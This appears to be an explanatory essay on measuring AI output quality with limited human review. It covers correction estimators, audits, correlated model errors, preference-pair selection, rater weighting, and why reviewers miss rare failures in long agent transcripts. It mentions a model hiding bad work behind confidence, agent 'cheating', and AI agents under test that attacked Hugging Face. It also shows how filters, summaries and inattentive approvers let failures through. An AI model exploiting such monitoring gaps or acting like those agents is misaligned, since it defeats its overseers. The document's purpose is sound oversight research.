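Developers often need a reliable overall figure, such as the share of answers that experts would accept, rather than the right verdict on every output. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, asks how many human reviews are needed to get that figure when a model rates every output. Kim uses experts' ratings of a sample to correct the model's average. A common practice is instead to discard those ratings after checking that the model agrees with them.

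Suppose a model rates 2,000 answers and accepts 90% of them. Experts review 100 at random, reject ten that the model accepted, and accept two that it rejected. In this sample the model accepted eight answers too many, or 8%, so the corrected estimate is 82%. If some answers are more likely to get a review than others, each difference counts in inverse proportion to that chance:

estimate = average over all *N* answers of [model rating + (reviewed / *π*) × (human rating − model rating)]

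Here "reviewed" is 1 for answers that a person reviewed and 0 for the others, and *π* is the answer's chance of being reviewed. A reviewed answer that had a one-in-ten chance stands for ten like it. Statisticians call this a doubly robust estimator, because the estimate is valid if either the predicted human ratings or the review probabilities are right. Because the developer sets the review probabilities, they are known, so a poor rating model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

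The number of reviews depends on *R*², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. Let *n** be the number of reviews that would give the desired precision without a model. Rearranging Kim's variance formula for equal review probabilities gives

*n* = *N*(1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n** − *R*²)

With *n** = 200, *R*² = 0.7 and 2,000 model ratings, 65 human reviews are enough. More model ratings hardly help, since the number of human reviews can't fall below 200 × 0.3 = 60. The developer has to estimate *R*² from a pilot, and an estimate that is too high leads to too few reviews. If the true value is 0.5, those 65 reviews give only the precision of about 126 reviews without model ratings, rather than the intended 200.

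It is also more efficient to review a larger share of the cases where the model predicts people's judgments poorly. In one of Kim's examples, *R*² is 0.8 for 500 cases of one kind and 0.3 for 500 of another, and the cheapest design reviews 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. The savings over equal review rates are modest, at most 12.9% in the set-ups compared. Even the cases that the model rates accurately keep some chance of review.

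### The errors that no one sees

Under a strict confidence threshold, people never review the cases the model is confident about. In the Gemini experiment, the model was wrong about roughly 111 of the 280 sentences that were sent to people and about 125 of the 1,638 that were not. More than half of its errors were therefore in sentences that people had no chance to correct. Even if the raters had judged all 280 sentences correctly, the combined accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

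Confidence based on agreement between repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that these self-consistent errors stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow larger. All four kinds of error detection method it tests are clearly weak at catching them, including methods that don't rely on agreement between runs.

The usual remedy is an audit in which people also judge a random sample of the cases the model was sure about. If careful reviewers check 10% of the 1,638 confident sentences, they should find 12 or 13 errors. Each represents ten, so the developer can estimate a total of about 125, give or take roughly 68. An audit this size corrects few individual verdicts, but the developer learns how far to trust the rest. It also gives some protection against a model that tries to hide bad work, because sounding confident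 doesn't lower the chance of an audit.

The audit has to be large enough to detect the error rate that matters. Xu and colleagues had people check less than 0.1% of the comparisons from the trustworthy end, to make sure the model had not badly misunderstood the task. In a pool of 50,000, that would be at most 50 comparisons. Even if people agreed with every label they checked, up to 5.8% of the labels in the pool could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. A check of that size is enough to catch a gross misunderstanding, but it would usually miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand cases.

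Auditors also need to be more accurate than ordinary raters. Suppose the model is wrong on 7.6% of the confident sentences and the auditors are wrong on 15%, independently. They will disagree on about 20% of the sentences, and the model will be wrong in about a third of those. A developer who counted every disagreement as a model error would overestimate the error rate nearly threefold.

### When errors coincide

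A second model would be a cheaper auditor than a person, but it may make the same mistakes. Simple agreement is a poor test of this, because two good models agree often just by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract the agreement that one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

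Two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is about 0.28. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model got more of the multiple-choice versions right (51% against 41%). Across 130 models, more capable models were more similar to each other, including models from different developers. The researchers note that they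 found a correlation but did not establish a cause, and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Mistakes in the answer key could inflate this figure, since two models that both gave the true answer would then appear to share an error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

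People may be more independent auditors of a model than other models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

The value of routing cases to people depends on how much their errors overlap with the model's. If people had made exactly the model's mistakes on the 280 uncertain sentences, they would have scored 60.5% and added nothing. In the second round, individual unassisted raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences the model got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong, so people and the model found some of the same sentences hard, but people were still useful. The overlap could be larger where the model is confidently wrong,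 for instance when a popular website repeats the mistake and a rater would find the same page. The auditor then agrees with the model, and the audit records the wrong verdict as correct. Finding those errors requires evidence that doesn't depend on either's judgement, like the benchmark tests that exposed the faulty cinema program.

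## Choosing comparisons that raters can answer, and weighing the answers

In preference training, the developer has to choose which two outputs a rater compares. One simple rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the pair for which the reward model's prediction of the winner is least certain. Another answer helps if the prediction is uncertain because there is too little data on what raters want. But if the two outputs are about equally good, raters choose almost at random and the developer learns almost nothing.

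### Information gain

Information gain separates these two kinds of uncertainty. The developer keeps several hypotheses about what raters want, and each hypothesis predicts the chance *p* that a rater will choose output A. Entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

It is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and zero when the choice is certain. The value of asking is then

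information gain = H(average *p* over the hypotheses) − average over the hypotheses of H(*p*)

The first term is the uncertainty about the rater's answer now. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew which hypothesis was true, so it reflects the rater's own wavering. Take three possible questions and two equally likely hypotheses:

| Chance of A under each hypothesis | Entropy now | Expected entropy once the hypothesis is known | Information gain |
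|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 bit | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling rates all three equally because the average prediction for each is 50%. If the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 55%, the averages become 54.5%, 51% and 50%. Uncertainty sampling then picks the coin toss, which still provides no information, over a question worth 0.71 bits.

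Using 0.95 rather than 1 for the best question allows for raters sometimes answering at random. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, assumed a 10% chance of this, however large the difference between the options. Under that assumption, the better option wins at most 95% of the time, and a single comparison can yield at most 0.71 bits.

### From disagreement to easy questions

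Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. They fitted three reward models, each to a different random sample of these choices. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) expresses this disagreement as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that predict a win for the first clip.

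This rule avoids pairs that every model judges the same way. But the formula counts only which clip each model favours, not how strongly. If the two hypotheses in the table were two reward models, the 0.95/0.05 question and the 0.6/0.4 question would both get the maximum score of 0.25, although the first provides about 25 times as much information.

Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Those tests used answers simulated from the true score, so confused or tired raters can't explain the failure. The researchers wanted to choose questions by the expected value of the information, but left that for later work.

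In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) used information gain to choose which questions a robot asks its user. They compared this with volume removal, a popular method that picks the question whose answer is expected to eliminate the most hypotheses about what the user wants. In their example, a robot that could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second asks whether the user would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. An answer would halve the range, but nobody can see the difference. They proved that a choice between identical motions gets the highest possible score under volume removal and the lowest under information gain.

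In simulations of four tasks, the robots learned faster with information gain than with volume removal. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, but only slightly fewer than with random questions. The researchers then recruited 15 people for two of the simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a mixed order. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks, and on the two simulated ones they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

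Bıyık and colleagues also let simulated users answer "about equal", which reduced the number of wrong answers. They derived a stopping rule that assigns every question a burden, such as the rater's time, and ends the questioning when no remaining question is worth its burden.

All of this relies on a model of how people choose, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. In their model, a choice is hard only when the user values the options almost equally. This assumption is reasonable for a robot's movements but fails for many language model outputs. The faulty cinema program is far worse than a correct one, so the choice between them would count as easy under this model, yet a rater with ten minutes may well get it wrong. A developer would need to estimate how often raters recognise the better output and use that estimate in the formula.

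### Whether chosen comparisons save labels

With language models, the reported savings depend a lot on what the labels are used for. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 models answer each prompt, chose two of the answers, and asked a large language model which was better. They used the resulting pairs to train a reward model and, separately, for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model without using a reward model, so that it becomes more likely to write the preferred answers and less likely to write the rejected ones. The scores below are improvements over the starting model on benchmarks that run from 0 to 1.

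| How the pair was chosen | Language model after DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertainty about which answer wins | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| One large and one small Qwen model, with no label | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large gaps worked better than 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match a full dataset chosen without active selection.

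Under DPO, a pair with a large gap can be useful even though everyone can guess the winner, because each pair is also an example of what to write and what to avoid. Information gain alone would seem to rule such pairs out. For the last row of the table, nobody judged the pairs. Melikidze and colleagues assumed that the larger model's answer was better, and this gave the best result of the four for DPO and the worst for reward modelling. Most of the sixfold saving is therefore weak evidence about how to find out what raters want.

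In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue for nearly the opposite approach, which is to ask raters about near-ties. In their setting, each prompt comes with exactly two answers, and the aim is to predict the winner of every pair. If the plausible range for the difference in quality lies entirely on one side of zero, the winner is already clear and the pair needs no more labels, even if the range is wide. A pair with a narrower range that includes zero still needs labels. They report that their methods need fewer labels than existing ones on real and synthetic preference data.

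This is compatible with information gain as long as the remaining hypotheses disagree about the winner. When the two answers are close, a reliable verdict takes many more raters. If raters choose the better answer 60% of the time, a majority of about 65 independent raters will be right 95% of the time, but if they choose it 52.5% of the time, the same accuracy takes nearly 1,100. For most purposes it is better to record a tie. UK AISI notes that raters should ideally spend little time on very hard choices, as well as on very easy ones, and asks whether people do this when they judge AI outputs.

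*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection in online DPO, where the model in training writes the candidate answers itself. The method picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the answer pairs with the largest predicted gap. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, it did about as well as random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The paper's explanation is that answers from the current model are already informative enough. It probably also matters that all the answers came from one model, so gaps as large as those between Melikidze and colleagues' 30 models were rare.

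In one exception, some training runs of a small Gemma model collapsed with random pairs, and its average score on general benchmarks fell by about 10 or 12 points, depending on the judge. The score hardly changed with active selection. The extra computing time would also matter less if people supplied the labels, because their time usually costs more. But language models or reward models supplied the labels in both studies, so neither shows whether people would find the selected comparisons easier or harder to answer.

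### Asking a specialist what the answer is not

A developer can also change the question so that it requires less knowledge. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to say that the heart is not the problem. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure a model's accuracy from such answers.

Suppose every question has *K* possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that field. A yes gives the right answer. A no rules out one wrong option, and each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. Let *q* be the share of these "no" cases in which the model avoided the ruled-out option. A model with accuracy *A* avoids it whenever it is right. When it is wrong, it has chosen one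 of *K* − 1 wrong options, so it still avoids the ruled-out one with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1). Therefore

*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1)

and solving for *A* gives

accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an accuracy of 70%.

Such an answer contains less information than an ordinary label, so the developer needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* of these answers to match the precision of one ordinary label. That is about four for the model just described, but 71 for a model with 20% accuracy on questions with 16 options. Yin and colleagues had a case similar to the second when they used a model to assign Japanese financial reports to 16 industries. On the smaller version of the dataset, the estimate from "no" answers alone had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, compared with 7 for the ordinary labels.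 Combining the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, reduced the standard deviation to about 6.5.

The experiments generated the specialists' answers from known correct ones, so they contained no mistakes. The formula multiplies any error in *q* by *K* − 1. If 3% of the "no" answers wrongly ruled out the correct option, the estimate would drop from 70% to about 65% for the four-option model and from 20% to about 13% for the 16-option model. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for noisy labels of this type but did not test them.

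A developer with only one model to evaluate can get more information from each label by consulting the specialist in whichever answer the model chose. That specialist's yes or no shows whether the model was right, so each reply is worth a full ordinary label. Choosing specialists at random has the advantage that the same labels can be reused for other models. Yin and colleagues used such labels to compare many candidate designs for AI agents, and the designs they found this way did better than hand-made ones on three benchmarks.

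Both versions need questions with a fixed list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in this form. For example, when a large software service fails, each team can say whether the fault lies in its own component.

### What more raters add

The usual way to deal with raters' mistakes is to ask several people and take the majority answer. If five raters are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, individuals were right 75.1% of the time, but combining about 5.5 ratings per sentence raised accuracy only to 80.6%, or 84.7% according to their appendix.

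The calculation fails because it assumes that every case is equally hard. The table shows three sets of cases on which the average rater is right 75% of the time.

| How often each rater is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% on every case | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 95% on half the cases, 55% on the other half | 80% | 92% |
| 85% on four-fifths of the cases, 35% on the rest | 83% | 80% |

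In the second row, the cases differ in difficulty, but raters are more often right than wrong on all of them. Extra votes are mostly redundant on the easy half and improve accuracy slowly on the hard half. In the third row, most raters make the same mistake on a fifth of the cases, perhaps because they find the same misleading web page. More votes on those cases make the wrong verdict more likely, which is why 101 raters do worse than five.

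Either pattern could produce results much like Jain and colleagues', and a developer can't tell which one is present from the accuracy of a small panel. The developer could find out by collecting many ratings on a few dozen cases with known answers. If the majority is still wrong on some cases after 50 ratings, more raters won't help on those cases, but better evidence might. Letting raters talk before they vote might also help if one of them has noticed what the others missed. UK AISI notes that discussion can have a large effect on a group's accuracy.

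### Weighting by confidence

Votes from more accurate raters should count for more. If raters judge independently, the best weight for a vote is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance that the rater is right. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the three is right 79% of the time. The formula gives the first rater a weight of 2.2 and the others 0.4 each, so the first always outvotes them and accuracy rises to 90%.

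UK AISI distinguishes two ways of weighing raters' answers. A developer can discount individual answers that a rater was unsure of, or discount raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. A similar idea works when fitting a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes models that give each rater a separate "rationality" parameter, and methods that use estimates of this parameter to decide which raters to ask.

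Weights based on stated confidence are wrong when raters misjudge how likely they are to be right. A rater who claims to be 99% sure but is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 4.6 instead of 0.85, enough to outvote five people who correctly say they are 70% sure. Developers can correct for this by comparing each rater's stated confidence with their accuracy on questions with known answers, provided that those questions resemble the real ones.

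Weighting votes by confidence helps least when raters share an error, because whatever misled them may also have made them sure. One programmer in Wen and colleagues' study was completely certain that a program was correct when it failed nearly three-quarters of the benchmark's tests. Four similar raters would probably have written similar tests and been just as certain, so weighting their votes by confidence would have strengthened the wrong verdict.

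### Working around shared errors

Even if nobody can identify the shared errors, a developer can ask how many it would take to change the conclusion. The Alignment Team sketched this approach, and it is the subject of Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). Suppose a conclusion requires at least 60 yes answers to 100 questions, and up to five of the answers may be wrong. With 80 yes answers, the conclusion holds whichever five are wrong. With 63, five errors could change it, so the procedure should report the result as uncertain.

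How much error a conclusion can tolerate depends on how it uses the answers. If an argument depends on all 100 of its steps, a single wrong judgement can break it, so limiting human error to 5% provides almost no protection.

Some questions have no answer that experts agree on. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, focus on tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main example is using AI agents to research whether the next AI model is safe. Competent researchers will disagree about how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Many oversight methods break the problem into smaller questions, but some of those will still have no agreed answer. Bowkis and colleagues think this approach is still worthwhile if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original, but they consider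 it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

When experts split six to four, a majority vote discards the disagreement. The developer can at least record the split and test whether the conclusion holds if the minority is right. Bowkis and colleagues also mention choosing and training judges more carefully and using structured methods to pool expert opinion, which they expect to help but not to be enough. They support their argument with examples rather than an experiment. One example is that most physics experts once believed in an aether that carried light.

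They also warn that separate findings may depend on the same mistake. In one of their examples, ten research papers each suggest that a model is not secretly pursuing its own goals, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. To put numbers on this, suppose a paper reaches a reassuring result 90% of the time if the model is safe and 30% of the time if it isn't. Ten independent reassuring papers would then favour safety by about 59,000 to 1. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, each paper is reassuring 90% of the time whether or not the model is safe. The ten papers together would then favour safety by only 10 to 1, and an eleventh of the same kind would make no noticeable difference. Testing the theory until the chance that it is wrong fell to 1% would raise the ratio to about 100 to 1.

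## Finding rare failures in long transcripts

So far, the raters have judged answers and programs that they could read in full. Many AI systems now work as agents, in which a language model runs commands, opens files, reads the results and decides what to do next, sometimes for hours. The record of this work is called a transcript. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, which introduces a tool for studying transcripts, points out that a single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about ten hours to read 200,000 tokens.

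Having more steps also makes a transcript harder to check automatically. Suppose a transcript has 200 steps, and a checking model wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000. If these errors are independent, the model will flag about 18% of harmless transcripts. To flag only 2%, it would have to wrongly flag just one harmless step in 10,000. Whether a step is harmful also depends on its context. Deleting a folder is routine if the agent created it a minute earlier, but not if it held the user's only copy of something.

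Serious failures are also rare, so nearly everything a reviewer could read is fine. Developers therefore use a filter to pick transcripts for people to read, and often another model to summarise them. The filter can skip a transcript that contains a failure, or the summary can leave the failure out.

### Twenty bad transcripts in 10,000

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 transcripts and does something seriously wrong in 20 of them. A filter flags 90% of the bad transcripts and 2% of the good ones. A reviewer then reads the flagged transcripts, recognises 80% of the bad ones and mistakes 5% of the good ones for bad.

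| Stage | Bad transcripts | Good transcripts | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent produced | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |
| Flagged by the filter | 18 | about 200 | 8% |
| Accused by the reviewer | 14.4 | about 10 | 59% |

The process finds about 14 of the 20 bad transcripts. The filter misses two, and the reviewer misses three or four of the rest. About four in ten of the transcripts the reviewer flags are good. Without the filter, the same reviewer would find 16 bad transcripts but would also flag 499 good ones, so only 3% of the flagged transcripts would be bad.

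At 200,000 tokens each, the 218 flagged transcripts alone would take one person about 2,180 hours to read, which is more than a working year. In practice the reviewer would get summaries or excerpts. If the summaries leave out the harmful step in 30% of the bad transcripts, so the reviewer can't catch them, the share of failures found falls from 72% to 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%. A perfect reviewer would raise this only to 63%.

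### What a random audit can rule out

Two bad transcripts are still among the 9,782 that the filter did not flag. As with routing by confidence, a random audit can show what the filter misses, but it works much less well when failures are this rare. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged transcripts, the chance that their sample includes at least one of the two is

1 − (8,782/9,782) × (8,781/9,781) ≈ 19%

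Since they recognise only 80% of the bad transcripts they read, their chance of finding one is about 16%.

The audit will therefore most likely find nothing. If a share *p* of the unflagged transcripts were bad, the chance of drawing *n* good ones in a row would be about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 1,000 clean transcripts the limit is 0.3%, or about 29 bad transcripts among those the filter passed, which is more than the agent produced in total. Allowing for failures that reviewers overlook raises the limit to about 37 transcripts. To be 95% sure that fewer than three remained, even flawless reviewers would have to read about 6,200 of the unflagged transcripts.

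An audit of this size would still expose a filter that misses a large category of failures. Reading the transcripts that the filter scored just below its threshold is probably a better way to find the last one or two failures. But those transcripts are not a random sample, so finding no failures in them would not limit how many there could be in the rest.

### What rarity does to the person looking

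The example assumes that the reviewer catches 80% of failures however rare they are, which is doubtful. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool in a jumble of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, people also decided much faster that a display had none, so some of the misses probably came from giving up too early. A developer who tests reviewers on a set that is half bad may therefore greatly overestimate how many failures they will catch in real use. The filter in the example helps because it raises the prevalence of failures from 0.2% to 8% before anyone starts reading.

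Other experiments have repeated the result with more realistic tasks. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes one with simulated airport X-rays, in which misses rose considerably as the share of bags containing guns or knives fell from 50% to 2%. The effect also applies to each kind of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports the same pattern when people watch a continuous stream for two targets, one rarer than the other.

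Vague instructions add to the problem. *How did I miss that?* models how radiologists overlook things they were not specifically looking for. Participants searched for specific targets and for anything in a broad category. When the category targets were rarer, participants missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific ones. A reviewer told to look for leaked passwords and "anything else worrying" is in a similar position, and may well find the passwords and miss the rest.

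### When rare cases make people stricter

There is also evidence for the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. After the first 200, blue dots became rarer for some participants, who then began to call purple dots blue. They did so even when warned that blue dots would become rarer, told to be consistent, or paid for consistency.

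One of the seven studies used written material. Participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. After 96 proposals, unethical ones became rarer for some participants, who by the end were rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than at the start. Participants who saw the same mix throughout did not change their standards.

Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback explained the difference, since Levari and colleagues never told people whether they were right. They had the same people do the dot task with and without feedback, and lowered the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. Once blue was rare, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback after every answer, and more when they got none. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so the shift was in how much blue they required before calling a dot blue.

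Lyu and colleagues suggest an explanation, which is that people try to behave in much the same way throughout. Without feedback, people notice only that they are saying yes less often, and compensate by saying it more. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and become more cautious. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found a similar split in visual search when targets went from 80% of displays to 20%. People missed more targets and gave up sooner with feedback, while without it false alarms increased and misses did not reliably change.

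People who review transcripts usually get partial feedback. If they accuse an agent, someone will probably investigate and tell them if they were wrong, but they may never find out that they cleared a bad transcript. None of these experiments tested such one-sided feedback, but if Lyu and colleagues are right, it should make reviewers more cautious about accusing, because the only mistakes they hear about are false alarms.

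### Remedies

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried. Having two people search together, forcing people to answer more slowly, and adding other, more common targets did not help. Detection rose only when the rare-target work, done without feedback, was interrupted by short bursts of search with common targets and feedback. Other researchers let people correct their last answer. This removed the effect in some simple tasks, where people had apparently pressed the wrong key too quickly, but not with realistic X-ray images of luggage.

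Lyu and colleagues' results suggest why the bursts work. In their experiments, people who had learned a standard from feedback kept using it in the next part, where they got none. A burst with many targets should therefore leave people readier to say yes, which would also explain why the bursts increased false alarms. In the transcript example, raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% while raising false accusations from 5% to 10% would find about two more bad transcripts and accuse ten more good ones. That is a good trade if a false accusation leads to an hour of rereading, but not if it shuts down a product.

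The feedback seems to be essential. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead of rarer, and again gave no feedback, people became less willing to call a dot blue. A developer who adds extra bad transcripts to the batch without giving feedback could therefore make reviewers more likely to accept borderline cases.

Planting transcripts with known verdicts gives the developer a source of feedback and also measures the reviewer. If the developer adds 200 bad transcripts to the 218 flagged ones and the reviewer catches 160, the catch rate is 80%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. With 20 planted transcripts, the margin grows to about 18 points. Known good transcripts give the false-accusation rate in the same way. The developer can then estimate how many of the real transcripts were bad:

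bad transcripts = (accusations − false-accusation rate × transcripts) / (catch rate − false-accusation rate)

With 24.4 accusations among the 218 real transcripts, this gives (24.4 − 0.05 × 218) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 18, the correct number. But the estimate is sensitive to the false-accusation rate, and would fall to about 12 if the developer believed that rate was 7%. It also depends on planted failures being as hard for reviewers to spot as real ones. Planted cases should include many kinds of failure, since people miss whichever kind is rarest.

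Reviewers' verdicts from an enriched batch also need correcting before anyone applies them to the normal stream. An accusation by the reviewer in the example multiplies the odds that a transcript is bad by 0.80/0.05, or 16. In a batch that is half bad, 94% of accusations are right, but among the flagged transcripts only 59% are. Stated confidence needs the same correction. Suppose a reviewer whose confidence is calibrated on half-bad batches says a transcript is 80% likely to be bad, which is odds of 4 to 1. The flagged transcripts include 18 bad ones and 200 good ones, so the corrected odds are 4 × 18/200, or 0.36, which is a probability of about 26%.

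### Approving what an agent does

Most of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures for a few seconds. Scanning a long log for one bad line is a fairly similar task, but following an agent's reasoning over hundreds of steps is not. Judging the research proposals is closer to reading a transcript, though each proposal is short and needs only one verdict. UK AISI's list of research directions includes the problem of human auditors facing a stream of data that is nearly all fine. It adds that people checking the work of AI agents may often be unfamiliar with the code.

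The most direct evidence on agents concerns permission requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were dangerous.

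To measure attention, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

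These misses are much more frequent than those in the visual search experiments, and a change in standards can't easily explain them, since the commands were not borderline. It seems more likely that most testers had stopped reading. The study has limits. Anthropic published it to announce that an automatic classifier would replace most of these requests, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the long and short sessions had similar testers, and a difference between the groups could account for some of the decline.

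The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. On commands like these, people who click through requests add almost nothing to a decent filter. They might add more if they saw fewer requests. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may simply find more to disagree with in a plan, but the gap suggests that they read it.

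Some users avoid permission requests. As of June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### Using models to search transcripts

Several tools now have language models do the first reading. *Analysis Plans* describes a common two-stage procedure in Docent, Transluce's system for analysing agents. A model first reads each transcript separately and answers a question about it, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and if so why. A second step groups the answers by cause. Someone who wants to know why an agent fails can then look at a few groups and open examples from each, instead of reading failures in the order they happened.

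The question has to be precise for this to work. A word like "cheating" can cover anything from deleting a failing test to reading a hint that the task's designer left accessible. Transluce offers a tool that turns such a word into a detailed decision procedure for the model to follow, and another for recording people's verdicts on individual transcripts. Docent can also write a report on a whole collection of transcripts. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, these reports cite every run behind each claim. Readers can then check whether the cited runs support the claim, but the citations don't help them find runs that the model overlooked.

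Inspect Scout, a tool from UK AISI, can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel. It uses "scanners", functions that turn part of a transcript into a readable result. One ready-made scanner looks for tasks a model refused on safety grounds, so that evaluators don't mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

Before relying on any of these tools, a developer needs to compare its verdicts with those of people who have read the transcripts. The developer needs to count misses and false alarms separately here too, since a tool that never flagged anything would agree with careful readers on about 99.8% of the transcripts in the example. The readers should give their verdicts before they see the tool's, as they may otherwise defer to it.

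### An investigation too large to read

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to work out what the agents had done and why, and they report on this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

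The investigators first had to work out whether they had the right transcripts, which was difficult. OpenAI initially gave them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the attack, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. To test this selection, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that had written it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

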